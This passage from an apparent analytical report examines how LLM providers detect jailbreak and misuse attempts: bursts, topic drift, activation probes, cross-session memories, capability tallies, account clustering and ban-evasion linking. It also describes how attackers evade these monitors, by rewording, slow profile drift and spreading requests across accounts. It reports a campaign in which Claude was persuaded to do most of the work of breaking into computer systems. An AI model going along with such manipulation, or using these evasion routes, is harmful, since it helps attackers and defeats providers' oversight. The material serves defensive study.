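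Larger datasets suggest that such bursts aren't very unusual. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that counted 760.5 million requests in 13.5 million sessions during one week. The average session therefore had about 56 requests, nearly as many as the burst in the pesticide example. On the general-purpose agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied themselves, one session in a hundred had 250 or more requests, but the median session had two, so no single threshold would suit both products.

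Speed and time of day have become less informative too. Nixon and colleagues analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a model-hosting platform over the year to April 2026. About half of a user's repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. The usual gap between a user's requests shrank towards the end of the period, which Nixon and colleagues think may partly reflect the spread of agents. On the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, automated triggers started 35.8% of tasks, and these tasks were spread fairly evenly over day and night. Activity at four in the morning used to be a reasonable sign of an intruder, but it may now come from a scheduled report.

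Such traffic can quickly cross an older threshold like the one in Elastic's overload rule. In the agent loops that Zheng and colleagues measured, the median time between requests was 8.3 seconds, or about seven requests a minute. The median input across all requests was about 70,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Two agents working at that pace through the same Azure resource would exceed ten long requests a minute and trigger the alert, even if they were only fixing bugs.

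A batch job can cause a burst on an otherwise quiet account. A shop that asks a model to sort 50,000 customer reviews in one night may send nothing for the rest of the month. Retry loops can be worse, because a program that resends every failed request adds traffic when the service is already having problems. Model launches cause bursts on many accounts at once. Zhang and colleagues say that a new model can quickly redirect traffic and cause a surge, though they don't measure one. A customer's own launch can cause a burst on a single account, for example if a newspaper reviews its app and the number of users triples within hours.

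The hardest case for a personal baseline is someone who installs a coding agent for the first time. Their daily count may go from 20 to several hundred and stay there. The deviation score will flag them, and the cumulative sum will keep rising until the provider updates the baseline. Counting only the messages a person wrote would avoid most of this, but it would also miss an attacker who uses an agent to search for jailbreaks, so the provider should still count refusals across all model calls.

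None of these traces separates jailbreak attempts from other use. They show that large bursts are common in ordinary work, so they help estimate only one term of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a burst given innocent use.

### One key, thousands of people

A single "user" on an API account may not be a single person. A client in *ServeGen* may be one person or a whole chatbot application. In one workload, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Nixon and colleagues suspect that some of their heaviest users are automated applications or proxy services, which pass on requests from others. According to *SMetric*, enterprise customers of Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's model platform, send requests through proxies that hide the requests' origin.

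Suppose 5,000 people use an app that sends all its prompts with one API key. Each user averages 20 prompts a day with a variance of 220, as in the earlier example, so the key carries about 100,000 prompts a day. If the users behave independently, the standard deviation of this total is about 1,050. One user then sends 60 prompts instead of 20. The extra 40 prompts would be 2.7 standard deviations on a personal account, but they are only 0.04 standard deviations on the key, which is too small to notice. Users also tend to be busy at the same times, which makes the total more variable and the extra prompts harder to detect.

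Extra refusals are hard to notice in the same way. If the model refuses 1% of innocent prompts, there are about 1,000 refusals on the key on a normal day, and another 50 from one determined person could look like chance variation. If the app attaches a code for each end user, the provider can run the calculation on that person alone, and the score for 60 prompts is 2.7 again.

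## Changes of subject

Burst detectors ignore what the prompts are about. Topic drift measures how far their subject has moved, however many there are.

The subject can change within one conversation, as when someone starts by asking how to keep aphids off roses and, forty messages later, asks about nerve toxins. It can also change across the whole account, so that this month's conversations have little to do with last year's. A provider can measure change within a conversation on an account's first day, because this requires no earlier history, but measuring change across the account requires a profile of its long-run subjects.

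Drift within a conversation and a change from the account's usual subjects can each occur without the other. If an account that has been used for cover letters and holidays starts a conversation in which every prompt is about pesticides, the conversation hardly drifts, but the account has moved completely away from its earlier subjects. A chemistry teacher's chat that slides from solvents to explosives does drift, even though chemistry was always the account's main subject.

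Almost all the published tests concern drift within a single conversation. Their error rates don't apply to an account-level detector, which would have to compare weeks or months of mostly unrelated requests. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether drift across an account's history is a sign of jailbreak attempts.

### From prompts to a profile

In the simplest profile, a classifier assigns each prompt to a subject on a fixed list, and the provider records what share of the account's prompts each subject gets. This profile doesn't show changes within a subject. If "chemistry" is a single entry, for example, the profile won't show an account's move from cleaning products to nerve agents.

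Alternatively, the provider can use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers). Texts about similar things usually get similar vectors. The provider can average the vectors of an account's past prompts and measure how far a new prompt's vector is from that average, commonly by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

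Averaging works badly for people with more than one interest. Suppose 80% of an account's prompts are about coding and 20% about cooking, and that the two kinds have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. The average points mostly towards coding, so a cooking question lies at a distance of 0.76 from it. A question on a new subject, at right angles to both, lies at a distance of 1. The cooking question looks almost as strange as the new subject, although the owner asks one every few days. A detector can avoid this by storing a separate average for each interest and measuring the distance to the nearest one.

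A provider can also track what the user is trying to do. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests using intent labels. With these labels, a move from asking for information to running code would count as a shift even if the subject stayed the same.

### The distance between two mixes of subjects

With topic shares, the provider needs a way to compare the old mix of subjects with the recent one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a mix *P* from a mix *Q* is

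D(P, Q) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

where *i* runs over the subjects. It fails when *P* contains a subject that *Q* lacks, because the formula then divides by zero, and a new subject is exactly what the provider is looking for. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gets round this by comparing each mix with the average of the two, *M*:

JSD = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

Suppose the account's profile is 80% coding and 20% cooking, and its recent prompts are 50% coding, 10% cooking and 40% a new subject.

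| Subject | Profile (P) | Recent (Q) | Average (M) | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| Cooking | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| New subject | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Adding half of each total gives a divergence of about 0.24 bits. The scale runs from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for mixes with nothing in common. The pesticide account would score 1, since none of the evening's prompts were about anything the owner had asked about before.

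A small sample can show drift even when the owner's interests haven't changed. If the provider looks at only five recent prompts from such an owner, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five will be about coding. That gives a score of 0.11 bits, nearly half the score in the example. The provider therefore needs to set a higher threshold for short sessions or wait for more prompts.

### How sensitive the new subject is

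A drift score doesn't depend on what the new subject is. The score is 0.24 bits whether the account's owner has taken up gardening or virology, so a second test is needed to assess how much harm the new subject could do.

This is fairly easy to add because a completely new subject contributes half its share to the score, here 0.20 of the 0.24 bits. The provider can therefore see which subject caused most of the drift and have a classifier judge how sensitive it is. A subject such as gardening would need no further review, while virology might lead the provider to look more closely at the prompts.

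A system that flagged accounts only for asking about sensitive subjects would flag working virologists every day. Also requiring a change from the account's usual subjects avoids this, but it misses people who opened an account to misuse it and have asked about nothing else since.

### The path of a conversation

A researcher can measure drift within a conversation by encoding each message as a vector and treating the vectors as points along a path. The path length is the sum of the distances between successive messages, and the displacement is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last. A conversation that leaves its subject and returns to it has a long path but little displacement.

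Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested whether measurements like these could predict whether an attack would succeed. They had one LLM attack four models, including a copy of itself, in 7,525 conversations of up to eight turns (a turn is one user message and the reply). Another of the four also judged the attacks, and rated 69.6% of them successful. Ozmen and Majumdar then trained simple classifiers to distinguish the successes from the failures.

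The first result, an AUC of 0.991 out of a possible 1, came almost entirely from the length of the conversations. Failed attacks ran for all eight turns by design, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Withholding the number of turns from the classifier made no difference, because path length grows with every message and provided the same information.

Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns, which left them with 2,926 conversations. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, recall was 66% to 69%, and precision was 29% to 32%. Since 21.9% of these attacks succeeded, flagging conversations at random would have given a precision of about 22%, so the shape of the path adds a little information. Counting words worked about as well as using a computationally intensive encoder.

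The remaining signal appears early. The AUC was 0.61 from the first two turns alone, while a recent version of LlamaGuard did no better than chance. The comparison is slightly unfair, because LlamaGuard filters for harmful content and the opening turns of a gradual attack contain very little.

The study included no innocent conversations, which is the larger problem for a provider. A provider would want to flag failed attacks as well as successful ones. The recorded conversations also leave out exchanges that the attacking LLM discarded after a refusal, but a provider would see those exchanges and could count them.

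### Drift inside the model

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, included innocent conversations and measured drift inside the model instead of in the text. As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers called activations. Kulkarni recorded one layer's activations after each user message and computed how far they had moved since the previous message and in total, along with three related quantities. A classifier, or "probe", scored each message from the activations and these five numbers. It flagged a conversation if any message scored above 0.5.

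An LLM wrote the first set of conversations, 1,125 for training and 797 for testing. The innocent ones covered subjects such as network security and crime fiction, to make them hard to tell from attacks. Each message was labelled benign, adversarial or "pivoting". A pivoting message steered towards a harmful request without yet making one.

With these labels, the probes for four different models caught 96% to 98% of the attacks and flagged only 0.5% to 2% of the innocent conversations. Kulkarni then replaced them with one label for each whole conversation. The probes now caught every attack, but they flagged 50% to 59% of the innocent conversations. This is probably because a whole-conversation label marks an attacker's harmless opening questions as adversarial, which trains the probe to flag harmless questions. The problem could easily be worse for account-level detectors. If a provider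 trains one on banned accounts and labels everything those accounts ever sent as an attack, it will mislabel many harmless messages.

Drift by itself did poorly on a mixed test set of 1,797 conversations. A threshold on the total distance caught 99% to 100% of the attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of the innocent conversations, presumably because innocent people change the subject too. A probe trained only on the five movement measurements had a false-positive rate of 57% to 74%, which fell to between 2% and 4% when the activations were added. This seems to support the case for a second test, since activations reflect what the model is reading as well as how far the conversation has moved. Kulkarni argues that content doesn't matter much, because removing 1,000 content-related features barely changed accuracy, but those were only about 1.5% of the features available.

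The probe also had to learn what ordinary conversations look like. When Kulkarni trained it only on LLM-written conversations, it flagged 99.1% of the innocent ones in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats. Adding real chats and a third dataset to the training data gave the study's main result, 89.4% detection with 2.4% false positives for the best of the four models.

That result combines easy cases with hard ones. On the real chats, the same probe caught 55.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.4% of the innocent conversations. Weighted by the number of innocent conversations from each source, its false-positive rates average about 4.6%, so the 2.4% figure may be somewhat too low. The labels for the real chats came from OpenAI's prompt-level moderation filter. A chat was labelled "adversarial" if the filter flagged a message in it, so any attack the filter missed would count as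 innocent.

### An audit of a drift monitor

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports the weakest result. It audits a monitor that rereads the conversation after each turn, scores how harmful it looks and adds up the evidence with a cumulative sum. The same method can add up small excesses of refusals. In this paper, "drift" means a sustained rise in the harmfulness score, not a change of subject, though a conversation that moves towards a dangerous subject should produce such a rise.

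Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 conversations of four turns each, 1,000 with each of six models.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| No successful jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak (a recall of 12.1%) and 523 of the 3,474 that did not (a false-positive rate of 15.1%). The likelihood ratio was about 0.8, so an alarm was slight evidence against a successful attack. Overall, 42.1% of conversations ended in a jailbreak, compared with 36.9% of those the monitor flagged.

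Differences between the six models don't explain this, although the monitor's alarm rate varied a lot between them. If alarms had been unrelated to the outcome within each model, about 362 of the successful jailbreaks would have triggered one, but only 306 did. One possible explanation is that openly harmful wording both triggers the monitor and makes the model refuse. The attacks that worked looked harmless turn by turn, so the cumulative sum barely rose.

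Pratap and colleagues describe no innocent users, so the 3,474 conversations appear to have been failed attacks. The 15.1% is therefore not the false-positive rate on ordinary users, which is the rate that matters to a provider and is unknown. If every conversation is counted as an attempt, the monitor caught 829 of 6,000, or 13.8%.

The monitor's designers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. Their published design did not specify how to add up the evidence. Pratap and colleagues chose the cumulative sum, so their audit partly tested their own version of the monitor. They also scored half the conversations with a simple keyword scorer and the other half with an LLM, but did not report the two separately. If the keyword scorer missed nearly everything, the LLM version could be much better than the pooled results.

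### Why the results differ

The likelihood ratios in these studies range from below 1 to about 11. Those for the first three rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Groups compared | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozmen and Majumdar, path of the conversation | Successful and failed attacks | 66–69% | 40–46% | 1.4–1.7 |
| Kulkarni, total drift only | Attacks and innocent conversations | 99–100% | 29–62% | 1.6–3.4 |
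| Kulkarni, full probe on real chats | Flagged and unflagged conversations | 52–58% | 5–7% | 8–11 |
| Pratap and colleagues, harmfulness score | Successful and unsuccessful attacks | 12.1% | 15.1% | 0.8 |

Much of the difference comes from the groups compared. Successful and failed attacks on the same goal have a lot in common, and whether one succeeds depends partly on the model under attack, so a detector has more trouble telling them apart than telling an attack from an ordinary conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that the supposedly negative examples in one of its test sets included direct attacks, and warns against reading the result as a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

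How many conversations a detector flags also depends on the data used to set its threshold. In the same paper, one detector flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations when its threshold was set on one version of a benchmark, and 20.0% when it was set on a reworded version.

How much of the conversation a detector reads also matters. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) scored each user message first alone and then together with the user's earlier messages. Including them cut the false-positive rate from 51% to 22% and the share of missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. Judging by the percentages, the test may have had as few as 82 innocent conversations, so the figures are rough. They are still decent evidence for stateful detection, but only within a single conversation.

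Newer test sets are designed to correct some of these faults. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) draws its innocent examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and matches their lengths to those of the attacks. This should prevent the mistake that produced Ozmen and Majumdar's 0.991. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) adds artificial innocent conversations that change subject, run long and grow more complex, because real ones rarely resemble attacks in these ways. The artificial conversations are a useful stress test, but they are harder to classify than normal traffic, so a false-positive rate measured on them will probably be too high.

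### The nearest test of account drift

The closest published test of drift across a whole account comes from social media. In *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis*, Seyler, Li and Zhai (2018) looked for hijacked Twitter accounts, assuming that a hijacker chooses different words from the owner. Because they couldn't know when a hijacking had begun or ended, they picked 50 random stretches of time for each account and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the words inside each stretch and the words outside it. They gave any word missing from one side a small probability there to avoid dividing by zero. A classifier then used the maximum, minimum, mean and variance of the 50 results.

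Confirmed hijackings are hard to find, so Seyler and colleagues simulated them. They took 99,912 accounts with 129 million tweets in total and, in about half of the accounts, replaced a run of tweets with a run from another user. Because about half the accounts were simulated hijackings, the likelihood ratios below can be calculated from the precision.

| Share of tweets replaced | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
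|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 68% | 9 |
| 25% | 75% | 82% | 63% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 65% | 69% | 56% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 59% | 60% | 52% | 1.5 |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the method works quite well when a hijacker writes half the tweets but barely works when they write a twentieth. If the owner of the pesticide account sent 20 prompts a day for three months, the 60 prompts on the last evening are only about 3% of the total. The provider has an easier task than Seyler and colleagues did, though, because it knows when the silence ended and can compare that evening with everything before it.

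The simulation also assumed that half of the accounts were hijacked. If only one in a hundred were, even the best likelihood ratio in the table would give a precision of about 8%.

Seyler and colleagues then ran the classifier on real, unaltered accounts and examined the 20 with the highest scores. Five were news accounts, four were spam and two were bots that reposted other people's tweets. Seven belonged to ordinary users, one was unclear, and one appeared to have been hijacked. Somebody had used it to post nearly the same message, with suspicious links, hundreds of times before its tweets went back to their usual subjects.

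The method mostly found accounts whose language varies a lot for other reasons, such as news accounts, whose vocabulary changes with the news. The researchers trained the classifier on simulated hijackings and expect that real examples would improve it. But their test for a real hijacking was partly circular, because it required two of four signs, which included a sharp change of topic and a change in posting frequency.

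The study was also about account theft. A chat account's owner who starts attempting jailbreaks may well keep writing in the same style, in which case only the subject will reveal the change.

### Ordinary reasons for a new subject

Eickhoff, Collins-Thompson and colleagues (2013) found that people depart from their usual interests in a significant number of web searches to meet a short-lived need (*Personalizing Atypical Web Search Sessions*). Chatbot users presumably do the same, for example when a boiler breaks or a relative is diagnosed with an illness.

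The timing of the change can help distinguish the causes. When a user starts a new job, the account's subjects change on one day and stay changed. A student's subjects change with the timetable, so a biology student may reach virology in the same week as everyone else on the course. On a shared account, the subjects alternate, perhaps between a teenager's homework and a parent's spreadsheets, and a profile that stores several interests should soon include both. Changes caused by curiosity tend to last an evening. If the curiosity follows a news report about bird flu, thousands of accounts will turn to virology at the same time, and the provider can compare each with the others. A jailbreak attempt may also last an evening, so none of these patterns rules one out.

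Profiles also change gradually. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared the first and last quarters of people's use of two services. Bing Copilot users covered about 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end, whereas light and moderate users of WildChat's chatbot explored more. A threshold tuned on one service could therefore be wrong for the other. Use can also shift across a whole population. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes how use broadened from mostly practical tasks towards personal and reflective conversations.

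Many users may have too little history for a provider to detect a change of subject. WildChat covers over 2.6 million users, but according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of them had a single conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. WildChat offered access through a third-party site, so an ordinary subscription service probably has more history per person. A provider can compare new users with similar accounts to see how unusual they are, but this doesn't show whether they have changed.

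Where a profile exists, the provider must decide how quickly to update it. Suppose the owner of the coding and cooking account starts asking about a new subject, and its share of the prompts grows by five percentage points a week. If the provider updates the profile every week, the first week's prompts score about 0.03 bits and later weeks' prompts score less, which is too low for any reasonable threshold to flag. After eight weeks the new subject makes up 40% of the prompts, and the score against the original profile is 0.24 bits. A provider that updates the profile slowly would therefore flag an owner who changed jobs two months earlier, but one that updates it quickly would let a patient attacker shift the profile gradually without being flagged.

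## Attempts spread over many sessions or accounts

Someone who wants a model's help with a forbidden project can spread the requests over many sessions. If they use the account every few days, there is no dormancy to measure. If they send a few prompts each time and the model refuses none of them, there is no burst. Topic drift stays near zero if the requests resemble the account's usual prompts.

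*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an OpenAI threat report, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, and it helped because each request looked normal. The owner of the pesticide account also spent the winter asking for cover letters. Timestamps, counts and subjects wouldn't distinguish this owner from the fraudsters, but a reviewer who read 20 of a fraudster's prompts together might notice that the applicant's name kept changing.

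Stateful detection can catch patterns like this. Published designs differ mainly in what they store from earlier sessions, because rereading every user's whole history whenever a prompt arrives would take a lot of compute.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues built a set of test questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had a model write difficult questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weaker models got wrong. The harmful prompts in the detection test were harmless-looking questions derived from refused ones like these. The innocent prompts were derived in the same way from questions that models answer freely.

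A version of LlamaGuard, a prompt-level filter, did badly on this test, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUC on ordinary jailbreak prompts was 0.71. Training the filter on a fifth of the test prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

The simplest stateful detector uses a rolling window: a model reads the user's most recent prompts, perhaps the last 30. This works well if half of them belong to the harmful project. But if the user also sends many ordinary prompts, the earlier evidence drops out of the window.

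Brown and colleagues therefore keep the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest ones. The trained filter scores every prompt, and the provider stores the 30 highest-scoring ones from each user's whole history. When a new prompt arrives, a second model reads the stored prompts, starting with the most harmful, and labels the user harmful or benign. The provider refuses all further requests from a user labelled harmful.

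The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller LlamaGuard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method seems to need a model that is good at relating prompts to each other.

The precision is less encouraging. The table shows it at thresholds that give 90% recall.

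| Share of harmful prompts | Judging single prompts | Judging stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that storing prompts is much better. But the first column of results appears to count prompts and the second to count users, which makes the comparison misleading because harmful prompts can become rarer while the share of harmful users stays the same.

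If these users also sent at most 400 prompts each, then when one prompt in 4,000 was harmful, no more than about a tenth of the "harmful" users would have sent any harmful prompts. The detector had no way to identify the rest, so its 17.4% precision is probably close to the share of harmful users in the test. Precision was hardly better when one prompt in ten was harmful, which suggests that the detector had to flag nearly everyone to reach 90% recall. The paper also lists "false positive rates", but each is 1 minus the precision, so they don't measure the share of innocent users flagged. The AUC of 0.86 is better evidence that the method works, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

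The design assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's prompts to a single account or some other stable identifier. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined user could switch accounts, but argue that each new account takes effort and perhaps a new payment method, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual.

### A memory of 50 messages

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge a history: reading each session separately, reading the full log in order, or reading a memory of at most 50 selected messages.

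The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, consists of 54 synthetic histories. In 26, an attack spans several sessions. Another 14 are ordinary, and the remaining 14 are innocent but designed to resemble attacks, for example with a long run of harmless approvals followed by a request for one more. Each history has a short policy that defines what counts as a violation, such as a rule that a customer-support assistant must never share passwords.

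To select messages for the memory, an LLM first writes example sentences that comply with the policy, and an encoder turns them into vectors. The program calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how they vary. It then gives each message from the user, with vector *x*, a score for how unusual it is:

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The score grows with distance from the mean, and grows faster in directions where the compliant examples vary little. A message enters the memory only if its score exceeds a threshold based on the 90th percentile of the compliant examples. If there are more than 50 entries, the program merges similar ones and keeps the text of the more unusual message. Claude then reads the stored texts, starting with the most unusual.

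Azarafrooz ran the test on two versions of the attacks. For the harder version, another model reworded the 113 sessions that Claude had flagged when it read each one separately, and Claude no longer flagged 90 of them.

| What Claude read | Original attacks found | Reworded attacks found | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, attack-like histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
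| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The detector that read sessions separately was bound to do worse on the reworded attacks, because the rewording targeted it. Recall also fell by nearly half when Claude read the full log, which is more surprising because Claude had every message and the longest log took up only about 15% of its maximum input. In six of the reworded attacks, Claude flagged at least one session when it read them separately but didn't flag the full log. Azarafrooz thinks the harmless sessions diluted the evidence.

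Pooling both kinds of innocent history gives likelihood ratios on the reworded attacks of about 1.3 for separate sessions, 2 for the full log and 6.8 for selected messages. The ratios would probably be higher on normal traffic, where fewer innocent histories look like attacks.

The experiment barely tests whether 50 messages are enough, because no attack history had more than 40 and the memory can never have filled up. A history of a thousand sessions would be a much harder test. The improvement must have come from leaving out unremarkable messages, from putting the unusual ones first, or from the different instructions that Claude received with the memory. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the instructions contributed.

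With only 26 attacks, the difference between 19 and 13 could also be partly luck, and Azarafrooz warns that the margins of error overlap. The judge and the model that did the rewording were both Claude models, so other models might behave differently. The benchmark groups each history's sessions in advance, so it doesn't test whether a provider could find out that they belong together.

### Counting what a user has obtained

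A detector that stores only some prompts has to select the ones likely to matter before the user's goal is clear. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) try to avoid this by recording what the model has given the user instead of what the user asked for.

Their detector, also called Magnet, needs experts to list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After each session, an LLM reads only the model's answers and marks each capability 1 if the user obtained it and 0 if not. The provider combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a capability marked 1 in any session stays at 1. It flags the user when the combined marks cover a chosen share of any attack's list. Here is an invented example for phishing.

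| Session | Login form | Email template | Hosting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 March | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 April | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This user has two of the three capabilities, though no single session provided more than one. Unrelated sessions in between, however many, would not change the total.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 histories. One read each session separately. The other kept the 20 most suspicious messages and was Isak and Dressman's own version of the kind of memory in Azarafrooz's study. The published percentages match the counts below if exactly half of the histories were attacks.

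| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 44.6% | 25 |
| 20 stored messages | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 72.0% | 17 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 75.0% | 21 |

This is good evidence for keeping some kind of record across sessions, since reading each session separately missed more than half of the attacks. It is weak evidence that Magnet works better than the stored messages, because their results differ by only five attacks and one false alarm. If one user in a thousand were an attacker, about 2% of the users Magnet flagged would be attackers.

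Isak and Dressman also argue that Magnet handles repetition better, because copies of one message can fill a small memory but add nothing to Magnet's total. With 25 copies of one session in the history, the stored-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's was 66%. But with 15 copies, the stored-message detector had higher recall, at 71% to Magnet's 62%. In principle copies shouldn't affect Magnet, yet its recall varied between 62% and 73%, so differences of about ten points are probably noise.

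Because the total never shrinks, heavy innocent use will slowly raise it. Suppose an attack requires four capabilities, an innocent user obtains each of them in one session in a thousand, and the provider flags anyone who has obtained two. After 700 sessions, the user has about a 69% chance of having been flagged. A web developer who regularly builds login pages and automatic emails would be flagged much sooner. The provider could let old entries expire, but this would help an attacker who works slowly.

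Magnet can only detect attacks that an expert has listed in advance, and Isak and Dressman tried it on just two, phishing and making an incendiary device. It also relies on one user ID covering everything a person does. If 5,000 people shared an API key, the total would combine what all of them had obtained, unless the app sent a code for each user.

### Finding groups of accounts

None of these detectors would show that one person was using 12 accounts. The provider has to compare accounts with each other to find that out.

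*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find attempts spread over many sessions or accounts. A model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and an encoder turns the summaries into vectors. Clio then groups the vectors with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. A model gives each group a title and a description. When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards groups that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety work it keeps them, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

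In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, decided that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role play, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio also led staff to several accounts reselling access to Claude.

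The role-play case is the closest to jailbreaking, though Tamkin and colleagues don't call the shared prompt a jailbreak. They say simpler text-matching tools would have missed several of these attempts. They report that Clio recovered the topics of almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, but that is much easier than finding coordinated groups, and they don't report how many of those Clio misses or how often it groups unrelated people. Clio also can't find a person who does something very dangerous only once, because one conversation doesn't form a group.

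In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a spying campaign that had used Claude to break into computer systems. Azarafrooz says that Claude did about 80% to 90% of the work, after the attackers convinced it over many sessions that it was doing authorised security testing. According to Brown and colleagues, each request looked plausible on its own. They add that Anthropic identified and banned the accounts as part of its response, but that Anthropic's report doesn't include how the activity was distributed among them. The case shows that a provider can find and ban accounts behind a campaign like this, but not how well it can link accounts that seem unrelated. Neither Azarafrooz nor Brown and colleagues say whether Clio was involved.

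### Reconnecting a banned user

A banned user may open another account, which starts with an empty history. The best evidence on how to recognise such a user comes from Wikipedia. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, collected 8,551 pairs of accounts, where moderators had already established that one person owned both accounts in each pair. That person had opened the second account after Wikipedia banned the first, and Wikipedia had then banned the second too.

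The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited, the text they added, the kinds of words they used and the timing of their activity. Niverthi and colleagues fed features like these into logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. They left out IP addresses, partly because two people in the same place can share one.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.85 for distinguishing a banned user's new account from ordinary accounts opened within a day of it. Once a new account had been reported, matching it to the right old account was much easier. The right account nearly always came first in the list of candidates, giving a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, an average in which first place counts as 1, second place as ½, and so on.

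The study also predicted which banned users would come back, with an AUC of 0.78. Returning users' first accounts had been active for a median of 18 days, with a median of 7 hours between edits. Other banned accounts had been active for a median of 4 hours, with a median of 3 minutes between edits. Returning users also used fewer swear words. So the users who evade bans are often those who edit slowly, whom a burst detector is least likely to flag.

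These results probably overstate how well the classifier works. The pairs include only people moderators caught, and moderators may have caught them by noticing the same similarities the classifier uses. Someone who came back with different habits wouldn't be in the data. According to Reddit figures cited by Niverthi and colleagues, moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders.

An LLM provider could compare subjects, wording and hours of activity in the same way, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on chatbot accounts. Writing style may be less useful there, because people can have another model write their prompts. Two accounts may then sound alike only because their owners use the same model.

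### False links

Linking accounts produces false matches mainly because there are so many pairs to compare. If a provider has banned 1,000 accounts and a million people sign up in a week, there are a billion pairs. A method that wrongly links one pair in a million would still produce 1,000 false links that week.

If thirty students type the same worksheet question during the same hour through their school's network, their accounts will match in wording, timing and address, but all three matches come from one lesson. Offices and universities also put many people behind one address. A prompt that spreads on a forum can make strangers look coordinated, and this could have been true of some accounts in Clio's role-play group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false positives and say that Anthropic doesn't take automated action based only on Clio's groups.

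Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or login token as well as IP address. A payment card is probably better evidence than an IP address, but families and companies share cards too. Nobody seems to have published how often these links are wrong on an LLM service.

Wrongly linking two accounts can also mislead a detector that accumulates evidence. If one person obtained a login form and another obtained an email template, neither has done anything suspicious. But if the provider merges their accounts, Magnet will record two of the three capabilities for phishing.

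### What it costs to keep and reread histories

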